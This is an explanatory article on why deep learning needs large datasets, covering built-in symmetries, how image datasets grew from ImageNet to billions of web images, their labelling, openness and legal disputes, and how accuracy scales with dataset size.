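# The data inefficiency of deep learning and the growth of training datasets

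## What does it mean to say that deep learning is data-inefficient?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks, programs that pass their input through many layers of simple arithmetic units. Millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine how a network behaves. To train a network to recognise objects in photographs, engineers collect photographs labelled with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the network's answers mostly match the labels.

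Data efficiency, or sample efficiency, refers to how few training examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Deep learning is called data-inefficient because it needs many examples, and the usual comparison is with people. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) points out that large language models need trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) before they perform well, and *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that babies learn language much faster and from much less data.

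### Training, testing and fine-tuning

A neural network trains in small steps. In each step, it makes guesses about a few examples, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the guesses are, and an algorithm called gradient descent slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the whole dataset is called an epoch, and most image networks train for many epochs. The number of samples seen is larger than the number of unique images because it includes repeats. ImageNet, the standard research dataset, has about 1.3 million unique images, so a network that trains on it for 300 epochs sees about 390 million samples.

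A network with enough parameters can memorise its training set, so researchers judge it by its test error, the share of examples kept out of training that it gets wrong. The test examples usually come from the same pool as the training examples, so a low test error is weak evidence that the network will do well on kinds of pictures the pool lacked, such as upside-down furniture.

Few people now train a network for a single task from scratch. *Are Large-scale Datasets Necessary for Self-Supervised Pre-training?* (El-Nouby, Izacard and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method, which is to pretrain a network on a large general dataset and then fine-tune it (train it more briefly) on the smaller dataset for the task at hand. Fine-tuning can require few examples. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) pretrained a network on 303 million images, replaced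 its last layer with an untrained one, and fine-tuned it on 19 varied tasks with 1,000 training examples each. It averaged 77.6% accuracy. The claim that deep learning is data-inefficient therefore applies mainly to pretraining.

Deep learning is called data-inefficient because of the data needed to train a model, not because of how much a finished model can learn in use. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou found that three recent models improved nearly as much as people did over ten rounds of a board game, but those models had already been pretrained on an enormous amount of data.

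### Data and compute

Data efficiency differs from compute efficiency, which is how little calculation a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, and improving one can worsen the other. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on compute. They trained language models far larger than that amount of text would normally justify, penalised large parameters up to 30 times more strongly than usual to limit memorisation, and averaged the predictions of several independently trained models. Extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models, they estimate that the standard recipe would need about five times as much text to do as well, even with unlimited compute. The result shows that data inefficiency can come from a training recipe chosen because it needs little compute, and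 need not be a fixed property of neural networks.

Which kind of efficiency matters depends on which resource is scarce. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes training runs limited by compute, by data, and by model size. To measure either data efficiency or compute efficiency, an experiment has to hold the other resource fixed. In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) fixed compute and varied the number of unique examples over five orders of magnitude, then made examples practically unlimited and varied compute over three.

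### Symmetry, by way of a chair

It is a little surprising that networks learn from images at all. Suppose a learner judges each new image by the training images nearest to it, with each pixel as one dimension. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) explains that with *P* examples in *d* dimensions, the typical distance between neighbours shrinks only as *P* to the power −1/*d*, so halving it takes 2^*d* times as many examples. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, which has 784 dimensions, that factor is 2^784, or about 10^236. Networks nevertheless learn to read handwritten digits of that size from tens of thousands of examples. Images must therefore have a great deal of regularity, and networks must be exploiting some of it.

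One such regularity is a symmetry, a transformation that leaves the right answer the same or changes it in a known way. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) uses the example of a chair, which remains a chair whether it is upright or upside down.

Take a photograph of a chair and consider only quarter turns of the picture, by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. These four turns form a group, a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. Two quarter turns make a half turn, which is also in the set. A 270-degree turn undoes a 90-degree one, and the 0-degree turn changes nothing. The orbit of the photograph is the collection of all the pictures that the group can make from it, here four. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein (2025), in *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*, give the two definitions that matter most for networks.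 Write *x* for the photograph, *g* for any turn in the group, *g·x* for the turned photograph and *f* for the network:

- Invariance: *f(g·x) = f(x)*. The network answers "chair" for all four pictures.
- Equivariance: *f(g·x) = g·f(x)*. The output turns along with the input. A network that traces the chair's outline should behave like this, since the outline of a sideways chair is a sideways outline.

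Rotating the chair itself is a harder case than rotating its picture. A photograph from behind shows surfaces that the frontal photograph lacks, so no rearrangement of pixels will convert one into the other. Perin and Deny say that designers cannot easily build this kind of symmetry into a network.

Building a symmetry into a network can reduce the data it needs, because a network that has learned one picture has then also learned every version of it that the symmetry produces. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein describe this as shrinking the set of functions that training has to search. A smaller set is easier to search, which helps when data are scarce, but its best function may be worse than the best one outside it. The symmetry must also hold for the task. A digit reader that was invariant to rotation could not tell a 6 from a 9, because half a turn makes one into the other.

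### What two kinds of network assume

An inductive bias is an assumption that designers build into a model before it sees any data. The two main families of image network differ in how much inductive bias they have.

A convolutional network slides small filters, grids of perhaps three by three weights, over the image and uses the same weights at every position. If a chair in the image moves ten pixels to the right, the filter responses do too, a property called shift equivariance. If the last step averages each filter's responses over the whole image (global average pooling), the result is invariant to shifts. Perin and Deny prove that a convolutional network loses that guarantee if its last layer instead has a separate weight for every position.

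Even for shifts, convolutional networks are only approximately equivariant in practice. Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella (2025), in *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks*, attribute this to aliasing, the distortion that comes from sampling a signal too coarsely. Most networks reduce the number of responses as they process an image, often by keeping every second one. Suppose a row of responses reads 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0 and the network keeps the first, third and fifth, so the 9 is kept. If the picture shifts by one pixel, the 9 moves to fourth place and is dropped. According to *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026), Azulay and Weiss showed in 2019 that even a minor shift can change a network's output substantially. Scanvic and colleagues also note that ordinary convolution is not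 equivariant to rotations or mirror images.

The vision transformer, introduced by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, has weaker built-in assumptions about images. It cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and processes them as a language model processes words, with layers of "attention" in which every patch can draw on every other. At the start of training it has no information about which patches are neighbours, and it must learn all such relations from the examples. According to the comparison in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024), it still keeps reduced forms of the assumptions that position does not matter and that nearby pixels belong together.

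Vision transformers, which assume less about images than convolutional networks do, proved less data-efficient but more compute-efficient. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers on ImageNet alone, the results fell a few percentage points short of convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million to 300 million images, the transformers caught up or pulled ahead, and the group concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". After pretraining on the 303 million images, one transformer reached 87.8% on ImageNet, against 87.5% for a large convolutional network with the same pretraining data, and used about a fifteenth of the processor time. The group cautions that training schedules and other settings also affect the compute required.

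### The hypothesis

If extra images can make up for a missing assumption about position, some of the images in today's huge datasets may be making up for other missing assumptions. Perin and Deny suggest something similar. They imagine a child who handles a few toys and sees them from every side, but sees heavy furniture from only a few. The child can learn from the toys that turning an object does not change what it is, and apply that to an armchair. Perin and Deny conclude from theory, and from experiments on rotated handwritten digits, that conventional networks have no mechanism for this transfer unless somebody has built the symmetry in. They write that this absence "could play a role in the notable data-inefficiency of current deep learning approaches". As signs of that inefficiency they cite three image datasets, JFT-300M, IG-3.6B and LAION-5B, each named for its approximate size.

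If a network cannot apply what it learned from the toys to an armchair, it needs pictures of armchairs in every pose, and of every other category too. The number of poses also multiplies with each kind of transformation, so eight angles, five sizes and ten positions make 400 versions of one chair. A dataset that covers all these combinations, even thinly, has to be very large.

This is a hypothesis about one cause, and Perin and Deny offer it in a single sentence of their discussion. They did not train on any of the three datasets or estimate what share of the images a network with such a mechanism would not need. They also leave open the possibility that networks might learn symmetries under other training conditions.

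Data inefficiency has other possible causes, which would remain even if a network handled rotation perfectly. Most categories of things are rare, so a dataset must be huge to include enough pictures of each, and Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that real life will always contain cases that no dataset covered. Labels that come free with web pictures, such as hashtags, are often wrong, and El-Nouby and colleagues observe that training on them takes a large amount of data to work well. Gradient descent changes the parameters only slightly at each step, so a network learns little from seeing a picture once. Networks also cannot act on the world as a toddler does when picking up a strange toy and turning it over. Dupoux and colleagues stress that a network receives a fixed set of data and cannot choose what to look at next.

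### Needed, or merely cheap

The evidence that Perin and Deny cite also has a problem. The size of a dataset shows how many images engineers used, which may be many more than they needed, because extra data that bring a tiny improvement are worth having if they cost almost nothing.

Kandpal and Raffel describe web text as virtually free to collect, and they estimated what it would cost to pay people to write it. They assumed writers who produce 30 words a minute without pausing to think, at $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. For the 64 language models they studied, the writing would generally have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. Developers who had to pay that much would presumably use much less text. Kandpal and Raffel also mention that a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run afterwards, which gives developers a reason to use more data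 regardless of how well networks learn. Their figures are only for text, but web pictures with hashtags or captions also save developers money because nobody has to pay for labels.

El-Nouby and colleagues tested how much of ImageNet is needed for pretraining by training networks on subsets of it, with more epochs on the smaller subsets so that every network received the same number of updates. They then fine-tuned the networks to identify species in photographs of plants and animals. With a method that hides parts of each picture and trains the network to fill them in, accuracy was 75.4% after pretraining on all of ImageNet, 75.4% on a tenth of it, and 74.8% on a hundredth, about 13,000 images. That method therefore gained little from the other 99% of the images. Another method, DINO, which trains a network to give matching descriptions of altered copies of the same picture, improved from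 70.1% with a hundredth of ImageNet to 78.4% with all 1.3 million images, the best score in the comparison.

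## How did image datasets grow from one million to billions of images?

Image datasets grew from about a million pictures to billions because their makers stopped paying people to check every label. Google, Facebook and OpenAI instead used information that already came with the pictures, such as image search signals, hashtags or captions on web pages. A few recent datasets have no labels.

The sizes below for the training sets of the models CLIP, ALIGN and BASIC come from a comparison in *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022). The other sizes come from the groups that built the datasets. For datasets with captions, the number of images is actually the number of image-text pairs.

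| Year | Dataset | Maker | Unique images | Source of labels | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | ImageNet (standard subset) | University researchers | 1.28 million | Software, then human checks | Yes |
| 2017 | JFT-300M | Google | 300 million | Algorithm using web signals | No |
| 2018 | IG-3.5B | Facebook | 3.5 billion | Hashtags | No |
| 2021 | CLIP's training set | OpenAI | 400 million | Text found with the image | No |
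| 2021 | ALIGN | Google | 1.8 billion | Web captions | No |
| 2021 | JFT-3B | Google | Nearly 3 billion | Semi-automatic pipeline | No |
| 2021 | BASIC | Google | 6.6 billion | Text paired with the image | No |
| 2022 | IG-3.6B | Meta (formerly Facebook) | 3.6 billion | Hashtags | No |
| 2022 | LAION-5B | LAION, a German non-profit | 5.85 billion | Web captions | Until December 2023; cleaned version since 2024 |
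| 2022 | WebLI | Google | 10 billion | Web text in 109 languages | No |
| 2025 | LVD-1689M | Meta | 1.69 billion | None | No |
| 2025 | WebLI-100B | Google DeepMind | 100 billion | Web captions and page titles | No |
| 2026 | ViSE | Meta | 10 to 15 billion | Captions and hashtags from posts | No |

### ImageNet and the price of human checking

The ImageNet dataset had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories when Deng et al. (2009) presented it in *ImageNet*. By 2011 it had grown to 14.2 million images in about 22,000 categories, according to Mahajan et al. (2018) in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*. Most researchers use a subset of ImageNet with 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories.

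The categories come from WordNet, a database that sorts English nouns into distinct concepts, so crane the bird and crane the machine are separate categories. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), software collected pictures from the photo site Flickr and web searches, and gave each one a provisional label based on the text or category it found there. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then checked whether the named object was in the picture.

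Workers make mistakes, so the team relied on votes. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), for each category the team first had workers vote on a sample of the pictures, and used the results to estimate how likely a picture was to belong to the category given its pattern of yes and no votes. They then collected votes on each remaining picture until that likelihood passed a fixed threshold. In a check of randomly chosen mammal and vehicle categories, an average of 99.7% of the labels were correct.

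That figure is the share of labels that are correct, and it doesn't account for objects left unlabeled. Workers only checked whether a suggested object was present, so a picture of a desk with a laptop, a lamp and a mug could be labeled just "mug".

The ImageNet team estimated in its slides that one person making two checks a second would need about 19 years to check 10,000 candidate pictures for each of 40,000 categories, with three checks per picture. The team instead used 49,000 workers in 167 countries between 2007 and 2010.

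Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) noted in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* that the largest training set had stayed at about a million images since 2012, while processors and networks had grown every year. They attributed this to the lack of any human-verified image dataset larger than ImageNet. Emam, Kondrich and colleagues (2021) found in *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* that new open labelled datasets were still roughly the size they had been in 2012. Most of that group worked for Scale AI, a company that sells data labelling, and they concluded that human labels remained indispensable. By then, Google and Facebook had been training for years on hundreds of millions or billions of images whose labels nobody had checked individually.

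### JFT-300M

Google already had a far larger supply of roughly labelled pictures, because image search depends on estimating what each picture shows. Sun and colleagues, at Google and Carnegie Mellon University, describe the JFT-300M dataset as derived from the data that powers image search.

An algorithm started with more than a billion pairs of images and possible labels, and used raw web signals, links between web pages and user feedback to keep the pairs most likely to be correct. That left 300 million images with 375 million labels. The labels cover 18,291 categories, including 1,165 kinds of animal and 5,720 kinds of vehicle, in a hierarchy up to 12 levels deep. Sun and colleagues used a hand-designed hierarchy to add labels the algorithm had missed, so that a picture with the label "apple" also counted as "fruit".

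About 20% of the labels, or some 75 million, are wrong. Some of the mistakes show that the algorithm relied more on text and web structure than on the images. For example, it confused tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses. Sun and colleagues could not estimate how many correct labels were missing, because nobody had listed everything in the images.

The categories also vary widely in size. The dataset has more than two million images of flowers and 131 of train conductors. More than 3,000 categories, about one in six, have fewer than 100 images each, and about 2,000 have fewer than 20. ImageNet's standard subset averages about 1,300 images in each of its 1,000 categories, so it can have more images of a given thing than a dataset more than 200 times its size.

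Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, later used JFT-3B, a version ten times larger, with nearly 3 billion images and about 30,000 labels. They describe the labels as noisy and the pipeline that produced them as semi-automatic. People verified some of the labels and helped remove offensive pictures.

### Hashtags on Instagram

Facebook, which owns the photo network Instagram, used hashtags as a different free source of labels. People add hashtags to their pictures so that others can find them, so many hashtags describe something in the picture.

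In 2018 Mahajan and colleagues selected up to 17,000 hashtags that matched nouns in WordNet and downloaded public Instagram images that carried at least one of them. They merged hashtags with the same meaning, such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos, and discarded the hashtags they had not selected. This gave them 3.5 billion images, which they made little attempt to clean.

Singh, Gustafson and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*, repeated the exercise at the same company, by then called Meta, with more attention to rare things. They began with hashtags that appeared more than once in public posts by users in the United States. Matching these to WordNet reduced about 75,000 raw hashtags to about 27,000 canonical ones, so that #dog and #canine, for instance, counted as one. They then collected public images with at least one of these hashtags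 from most of the world, and used automated filters to remove potentially offensive ones.

The last step was resampling, which changes how often each picture appears in training. A few hashtags are extremely common and most are rare, so a network that saw every picture equally often would train mostly on the common ones. Singh and colleagues weighted pictures by the inverse square root of the frequency of their hashtags. Suppose #dog appears on 100 million pictures and #otter on one million. The weighting would reduce the number of dogs the network sees for every otter from 100 to 10. Pictures with a hashtag that occurred on fewer than 5,000 images were boosted further and appeared about 100 times as often. After resampling, 30% of the training examples came from this rare group.

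The dataset's name, IG-3.6B, refers to its 3.6 billion unique images. Because the rare ones repeat, one epoch contains about 5 billion samples.

Hashtags have faults that resampling does not fix. Some, such as #repost, do not describe the picture. Two people may use different hashtags for the same thing, or the same hashtag for different things. Singh and colleagues add that hashtags seldom cover everything in a picture, so training treats many correct answers as wrong. Training also splits the target probability equally among a picture's hashtags. If a beach photograph is tagged #dog, #sea, #sand and #ball, the network is trained to give "dog" a probability of one quarter, even if the dog fills the frame.

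### Captions and LAION-5B

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from pictures and their accompanying text, without a list of categories. It turns each picture and each caption into a list of numbers, all of the same length. Training adjusts the network until the lists for a matching picture and caption point in nearly the same direction. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures how well they match, and it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

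OpenAI released CLIP but kept its 400 million training pairs private, and Google released neither ALIGN nor BASIC. Schuhmann and colleagues wanted a dataset of that kind that anybody could use, and LAION, the non-profit association through which many of them worked, built one with open-source software. They started from Common Crawl, an organisation that has been copying web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot roughly every month. They built LAION-5B in these steps:

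1. They searched the code of the saved web pages for image tags, and kept those with alt-text. Alt-text is a short description that a web author writes for cases where the picture cannot appear, and screen readers read it aloud to blind users.
2. Software guessed the language of each text and sorted it as English, another language or undetermined. The undetermined texts were mostly short names of products and places.
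3. About 300 small rented computers downloaded the pictures. Each could process 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes, so 50 billion links would take the whole group roughly four to six months.
4. They dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, along with malicious, oversized or redundant pictures.
5. A CLIP model compared each remaining picture with its text. They deleted English pairs with a similarity below 0.28, and pairs in other languages, which they scored with a multilingual version of CLIP, below 0.26.

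The last step removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs. Of these, 2.32 billion are in English, 2.26 billion are in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion have no clear language.

Filtering with CLIP makes the public dataset depend on a private one. A pair was kept if CLIP, which was trained on OpenAI's 400 million unpublished pairs, scored it as a good match, so whatever CLIP recognised poorly was more likely to be removed. Schuhmann and colleagues also used an early and fairly small CLIP model, because OpenAI had not released the larger ones when they started.

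The surviving captions are short and often clumsy. A search of the dataset for a dog rolling in the snow at sunset brings up a picture captioned "sun snow dog". Some are strings of keywords that web authors wrote to attract search engines. Still, the captions roughly describe their pictures, and they name things that no fixed list of categories would include.

### Past ten billion

Google's WebLI reached 10 billion pairs in 2022. According to *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), its texts are in 109 languages, and Google used it to train the SigLIP models, which work much like CLIP. The largest reported datasets stayed at about that size until Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built WebLI-100B, described in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025). With 100 billion pairs, it is the largest image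 dataset reported so far.

Wang and colleagues did much less filtering than LAION. They used two of Google's commercial tools to remove harmful images and personal information, and they removed images that appear in any of more than 90 common tests. To keep the dataset as varied as possible, they did not filter by quality or language. They paired each image with its alt-text and the title of the page it came from.

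Meta's latest dataset draws on an even larger raw pool but keeps a much smaller share of it. In *Xray-Visual Models*, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) began with more than 100 billion images and videos from Facebook and Instagram. They stripped web addresses, emojis and user names from the captions, kept only the English ones, and resampled the data so that rare concepts appeared more often and common ones less often. They then used another CLIP-like model to remove pairs whose image and text matched poorly. The paper gives the size of the image dataset, ViSE, as "over 15 billion" pairs in one place and about 10 billion in another, which is the final size after filtering.

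### What the larger datasets gave up

Each of these free sources of labels lowered the quality of the supervision, the information a network receives about the right answer for each picture. From ImageNet to JFT-300M, the number of images rose more than 200-fold, while the share of correct labels fell from nearly all to about 80%. Emam and colleagues note that the share for the Instagram hashtags is unknown.

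Singh and colleagues found results suggesting that the 3.6 billion images with hashtags supply about as much supervision as the 300 million images of JFT, a ratio of about twelve to one. They warn that other differences between the systems they compared prevent an exact answer. If the ratio is even roughly right, much of the growth from 300 million to 3.6 billion images made up for worse labels and should not count as evidence that networks had come to need twelve times as many images.

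Schuhmann and colleagues describe how datasets with captions also grew as curation became looser. People wrote the captions for MS-COCO, a dataset of 330,000 images. Google's Conceptual Captions instead used heavily cleaned alt-text from the web and contained 3 million image-caption pairs. Researchers later relaxed the cleaning rules and got 12 million pairs, and ALIGN reached 1.8 billion.

Captions are less reliable per picture than labels from a fixed list, but they can describe more. JFT-300M has 18,291 categories and IG-3.6B about 27,000, and their labels cannot name anything else. A caption can name a particular bridge or a regional dish, and it can describe how things relate, as in a dog on a sofa.

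The last step in this sequence was to drop labels altogether, but this did not produce the largest dataset. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta collected about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and automatically selected 1,689 million of them for variety, forming the LVD-1689M dataset. The network learns from the images alone, using a later version of the DINO method. LVD-1689M is less than half the size of the hashtag dataset that Facebook had used seven years earlier. Unlabelled images are the easiest kind to collect, so the dataset's size reflects a choice about which images are useful more than a shortage of supply.

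Singh and colleagues describe a trade-off between the three kinds of training. Human labels give a strong signal for each picture, but people take too long to produce them in large numbers. Training without labels extends easily to billions of pictures, but each one provides hardly any information about meaning. Hashtags and captions fall in between, both in the strength of their signal and in how easily they scale.

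Captions written by other models have since become another source of supervision. Mishra and colleagues used a model trained on Facebook and Instagram videos to write new captions for their data. For videos, the new captions were better than the users' own for matching clips with text, but they lowered accuracy at classifying the clips. The group suspected that the cause was repetitive wording, which they found in about 3% of the video captions, and used a small language model to rewrite them. Synthetic captions require computing time instead of paid labour, and they can describe only what the captioning model already recognises.

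### Unique images and samples seen

The number of unique images in a dataset is easy to confuse with the number of samples seen in training, which includes repeats. The two have grown at very different rates. Where a paper gives only epochs, multiplying them by the number of images gives the samples seen:

| Training run | Unique images | Samples seen | Average showings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
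| ImageNet, standard schedule | 1.2 million | 144 million | 120 |
| JFT-300M, Sun and colleagues | 300 million | 1.2 billion | 4 |
| IG-3.5B, Mahajan and colleagues | 3.5 billion | 7 billion | 2 |
| IG-3.6B, Singh and colleagues | 3.6 billion | 10 billion | About 3 |
| Perception Encoder (Meta) | 5.4 billion | 86 billion | About 16 |

Between ImageNet and IG-3.5B, the number of unique images grew nearly 3,000-fold, but the number of training samples, counting repeats, grew only about 50-fold because each image was repeated far fewer times.

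In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's image model of the same name on 5.4 billion image-text pairs but showed it 86 billion samples, counting repeats. The dataset had 18 times as many unique images as JFT, which had 300 million eight years earlier. Comparing the 86 billion samples with JFT's 300 million images would wrongly suggest that datasets had grown nearly 300-fold.

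Bolya and colleagues repeated pictures so many times because each picture becomes a somewhat new task when it appears with different captions. Their method, like CLIP's, gives the network a batch of picture-caption pairs (131,000 in the largest run) and trains it to match each picture with its own caption. A picture of a spaniel is easy to match when the other captions are about trains and soup, and hard when several of them mention spaniels.

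Researchers sometimes confuse the number of different images in a dataset with the number a network sees during training, repeats included. *DINOv3* describes the Perception Encoder and Google's SigLIP 2 as "training on more than 40B image-text pairs", but the Perception Encoder had 5.4 billion different pairs and SigLIP 2 had 10 billion. Zhai and colleagues call larger networks more "sample efficient" because they reach a given error after seeing fewer images, repeats included, from the same pool of three billion. Their claim is about the length of training and doesn't establish how many different images must be collected.

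The number of unique images is usually more relevant to data efficiency than the number of samples seen, because it reflects how much variety the network received. The number of samples seen is closer to a measure of compute. Wang and colleagues separated the two by showing every network up to 100 billion samples, drawn from 1 billion, 10 billion or 100 billion unique pairs. At 100 billion samples, a network had seen each pair in the smallest dataset 100 times and each pair in the largest once. Because the amount of training was the same, any difference between the networks came from the variety of the images.

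The number of unique images can also shrink much more than the number of samples seen in training. In *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained the network LingBot-Vision at the company Robbyant on 161 million images selected from about 2 billion. That is about a tenth as many unique images as DINOv3 used, but the number of samples seen fell only to somewhat less than a third of DINOv3's.

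### Who can check the data

ImageNet's images and labels are public, which is how people found its faults. The companies that built JFT and the Instagram datasets have kept them private. Mahajan and colleagues pointed out that anyone can browse Instagram by hashtag to see the kind of pictures they used, but admitted that other groups could not identify or download the exact images. As a result, nobody outside the company could repeat the experiment.

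Researchers disagree about how JFT got its labels. Sun and colleagues wrote that people neither annotated nor cleaned the labels of JFT-300M. Singh and colleagues, who worked for a competitor, took the description of JFT-3B's semi-automatic pipeline as a sign of manual work, so they classed the JFT datasets as human-supervised, though they acknowledged that little was known about how the data was collected. Their estimate that twelve pictures with hashtags equal one JFT picture depends on labels they could not inspect.

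Private datasets also make test scores hard to judge. A huge web collection probably contains some of the test images, and a network may remember them. Zhai and colleagues removed 927,000 images from JFT-3B that nearly duplicated images in their evaluation datasets. Mahajan and colleagues searched their Instagram data for copies of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and found 150. Readers have to trust the companies' own searches because they cannot inspect either dataset.

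LAION-5B was meant to open up research on large image-text models, which Schuhmann and colleagues said had become concentrated in a few industrial laboratories. They presented the release as the wider community's first chance to audit a dataset of this size, and advised against using it in finished products. Their classifier flagged about 3% of the images as pornographic or sexual, and they tagged these instead of deleting them so that users could decide whether to include them. They used a CLIP-based filter to remove illegal material, but warned that no automatic filter was perfect.

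In December 2023 researchers at Stanford University reported that LAION-5B included images of child sexual abuse, which the filter had missed. LAION withdrew the dataset and in 2024 released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. LAION distributes only a list of web addresses and captions, so removing an address does not remove the picture from the web or from copies that people had already downloaded. It also does not undo the training of models that had already used the picture.

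The Stanford researchers could examine LAION-5B because it was public, but nobody outside Google or Meta can examine WebLI-100B or the Instagram datasets. Both companies describe automatic filters, though Singh and colleagues concede that theirs are "certainly not perfect". The lack of a similar scandal over the private datasets is therefore only weak evidence that they are cleaner.

LAION's openness also exposed it to a copyright lawsuit. Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer from Berlin, sued after finding that LAION had used one of his pictures. LAION publishes only links, but it had to download each picture to compare it with its caption. Kneschke sought an order against the use of his photograph, and the Regional Court of Hamburg rejected his claim on 27 September 2024. The city's Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal on 10 December 2025, according to the legal blog Technology's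 Legal Edge (2025).

Both courts relied on a copyright exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works to analyse them automatically. The law firm Freshfields explains that the appeal court found LAION covered by both versions of the exception, one for scientific research and one for general use. Rights holders can opt out of the general version, and Kneschke argued that he had. The court held that his opt-out did not count because machines could not read it. heise online's *AI Training* reports that the judges allowed him to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil cases.

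That court heard the case on 3 September 2026, according to the news agency report *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026). Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) reports that it is due to rule on 17 December, so the two decisions in LAION's favour are not yet final. Freshfields considers the appeal court's reading of the exception relevant to AI developers throughout the European Union.

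## How much does a model improve when its dataset grows?

Larger datasets make models more accurate, but each equal improvement takes several times as many images as the one before. In a comparison by Singh and colleagues, the best network trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million images classified 85.5% of the ImageNet test images correctly, and the best one pretrained on nearly three billion images classified 90.5% correctly. Using a dataset more than 2,000 times larger and a network about 20 times larger therefore cut the error rate by roughly a third.

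### Ten times the images, five more points

Sun and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-101, a convolutional network with 101 layers, on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million JFT images and on all 300 million. They then fine-tuned each copy for object detection, which means drawing a box around every object in a picture and naming it. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the detection score (out of 100) rose with the logarithm of the number of JFT images, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. A network pretrained on 30 million images scored 31.9, and one pretrained on 300 million scored 36.8. They found the same pattern for labeling every pixel in a picture.

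The gain on ImageNet was smaller. A ResNet-101 trained from scratch on ImageNet reached 77.5% accuracy, and one pretrained on JFT-300M and fine-tuned on ImageNet reached 79.2%. About 5,500 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images had near-duplicates in JFT-300M, but the gap remained when the researchers removed those images from the test.

Larger networks gained more from the extra images. Switching from ImageNet to JFT-300M raised a 50-layer ResNet's detection score by 1.87 points and a 152-layer ResNet's by 3 points. Another group had earlier trained older networks on 100 million Flickr pictures and seen detection scores level off. Sun and colleagues thought this was mainly because those networks were too small.

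Every network trained for four epochs, so the experiment mixes the effect of more unique images with the effect of longer training. The network with 300 million images saw 30 times as many samples as the one with 10 million. Training longer on the same images also helps. On the full dataset, the detection score was 35.0 after 1.3 epochs and 36.8 after four. A network trained on ImageNet for about 150 epochs scored 34.5, while one trained on 30 million JFT images scored 31.9 after seeing a broadly similar number of samples.

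Sun and colleagues also gave reasons why their figures may understate the value of data. They had chosen their training settings using datasets of a million images, and they trained on JFT-300M for only four of the ten epochs they had planned, because those four took two months on 50 processors. In summary, they wrote that "modest performance improvements are still possible for exponential increases of the data".

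### The power law

Most later researchers describe the slowdown with a power law, which is about error instead of accuracy. If *D* is the number of training examples, then

error ∝ *D*^(−β)

where β, the data exponent, is a positive number that researchers fit to measurements. To halve the error, *D* has to grow by a factor *k* such that *k*^(−β) = 1/2, which gives *k* = 2^(1/β). At β = 0.5 that is 2², or 4 times the data. At β = 0.2 it is 2⁵, or 32 times.

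Suppose a network trained on a million images gets 10% of its test images wrong. At β = 0.5, it needs 4 million images to reach 5% error and 16 million to reach 2.5%. At β = 0.2, it needs 32 million to reach 5% and just over a billion to reach 2.5%.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured exponents for several tasks in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), using about 50 years of processor time. They trained networks on larger and larger random fractions of a dataset and searched for the best network size for each fraction. The right-hand column below shows the results of the halving formula for their exponents.

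| Task and measure of error | β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, correct answer not among five guesses | 0.488 | 4 times |
| ImageNet, first guess wrong | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition, wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| German-to-English translation, wrong words or word pieces | 0.128 | 220 times |
| Predicting the next character of a text, loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
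| Predicting the next word of a text, loss | 0.066 | 39,000 times |

Theorists had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, so real networks improved more slowly with added data than the theory suggested. Better network designs lowered the whole error curve but left its steepness unchanged, and two different designs for predicting words had almost the same exponent. Hestness and colleagues wrote that they had found nothing that affected the exponent. Later researchers have had some success in changing it by building symmetries into networks and discarding redundant images.

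The two ImageNet rows come from the same networks, so an exponent depends on the scoring method as well as on how well the network learns. Two exponents are comparable only if they describe the same kind of error.

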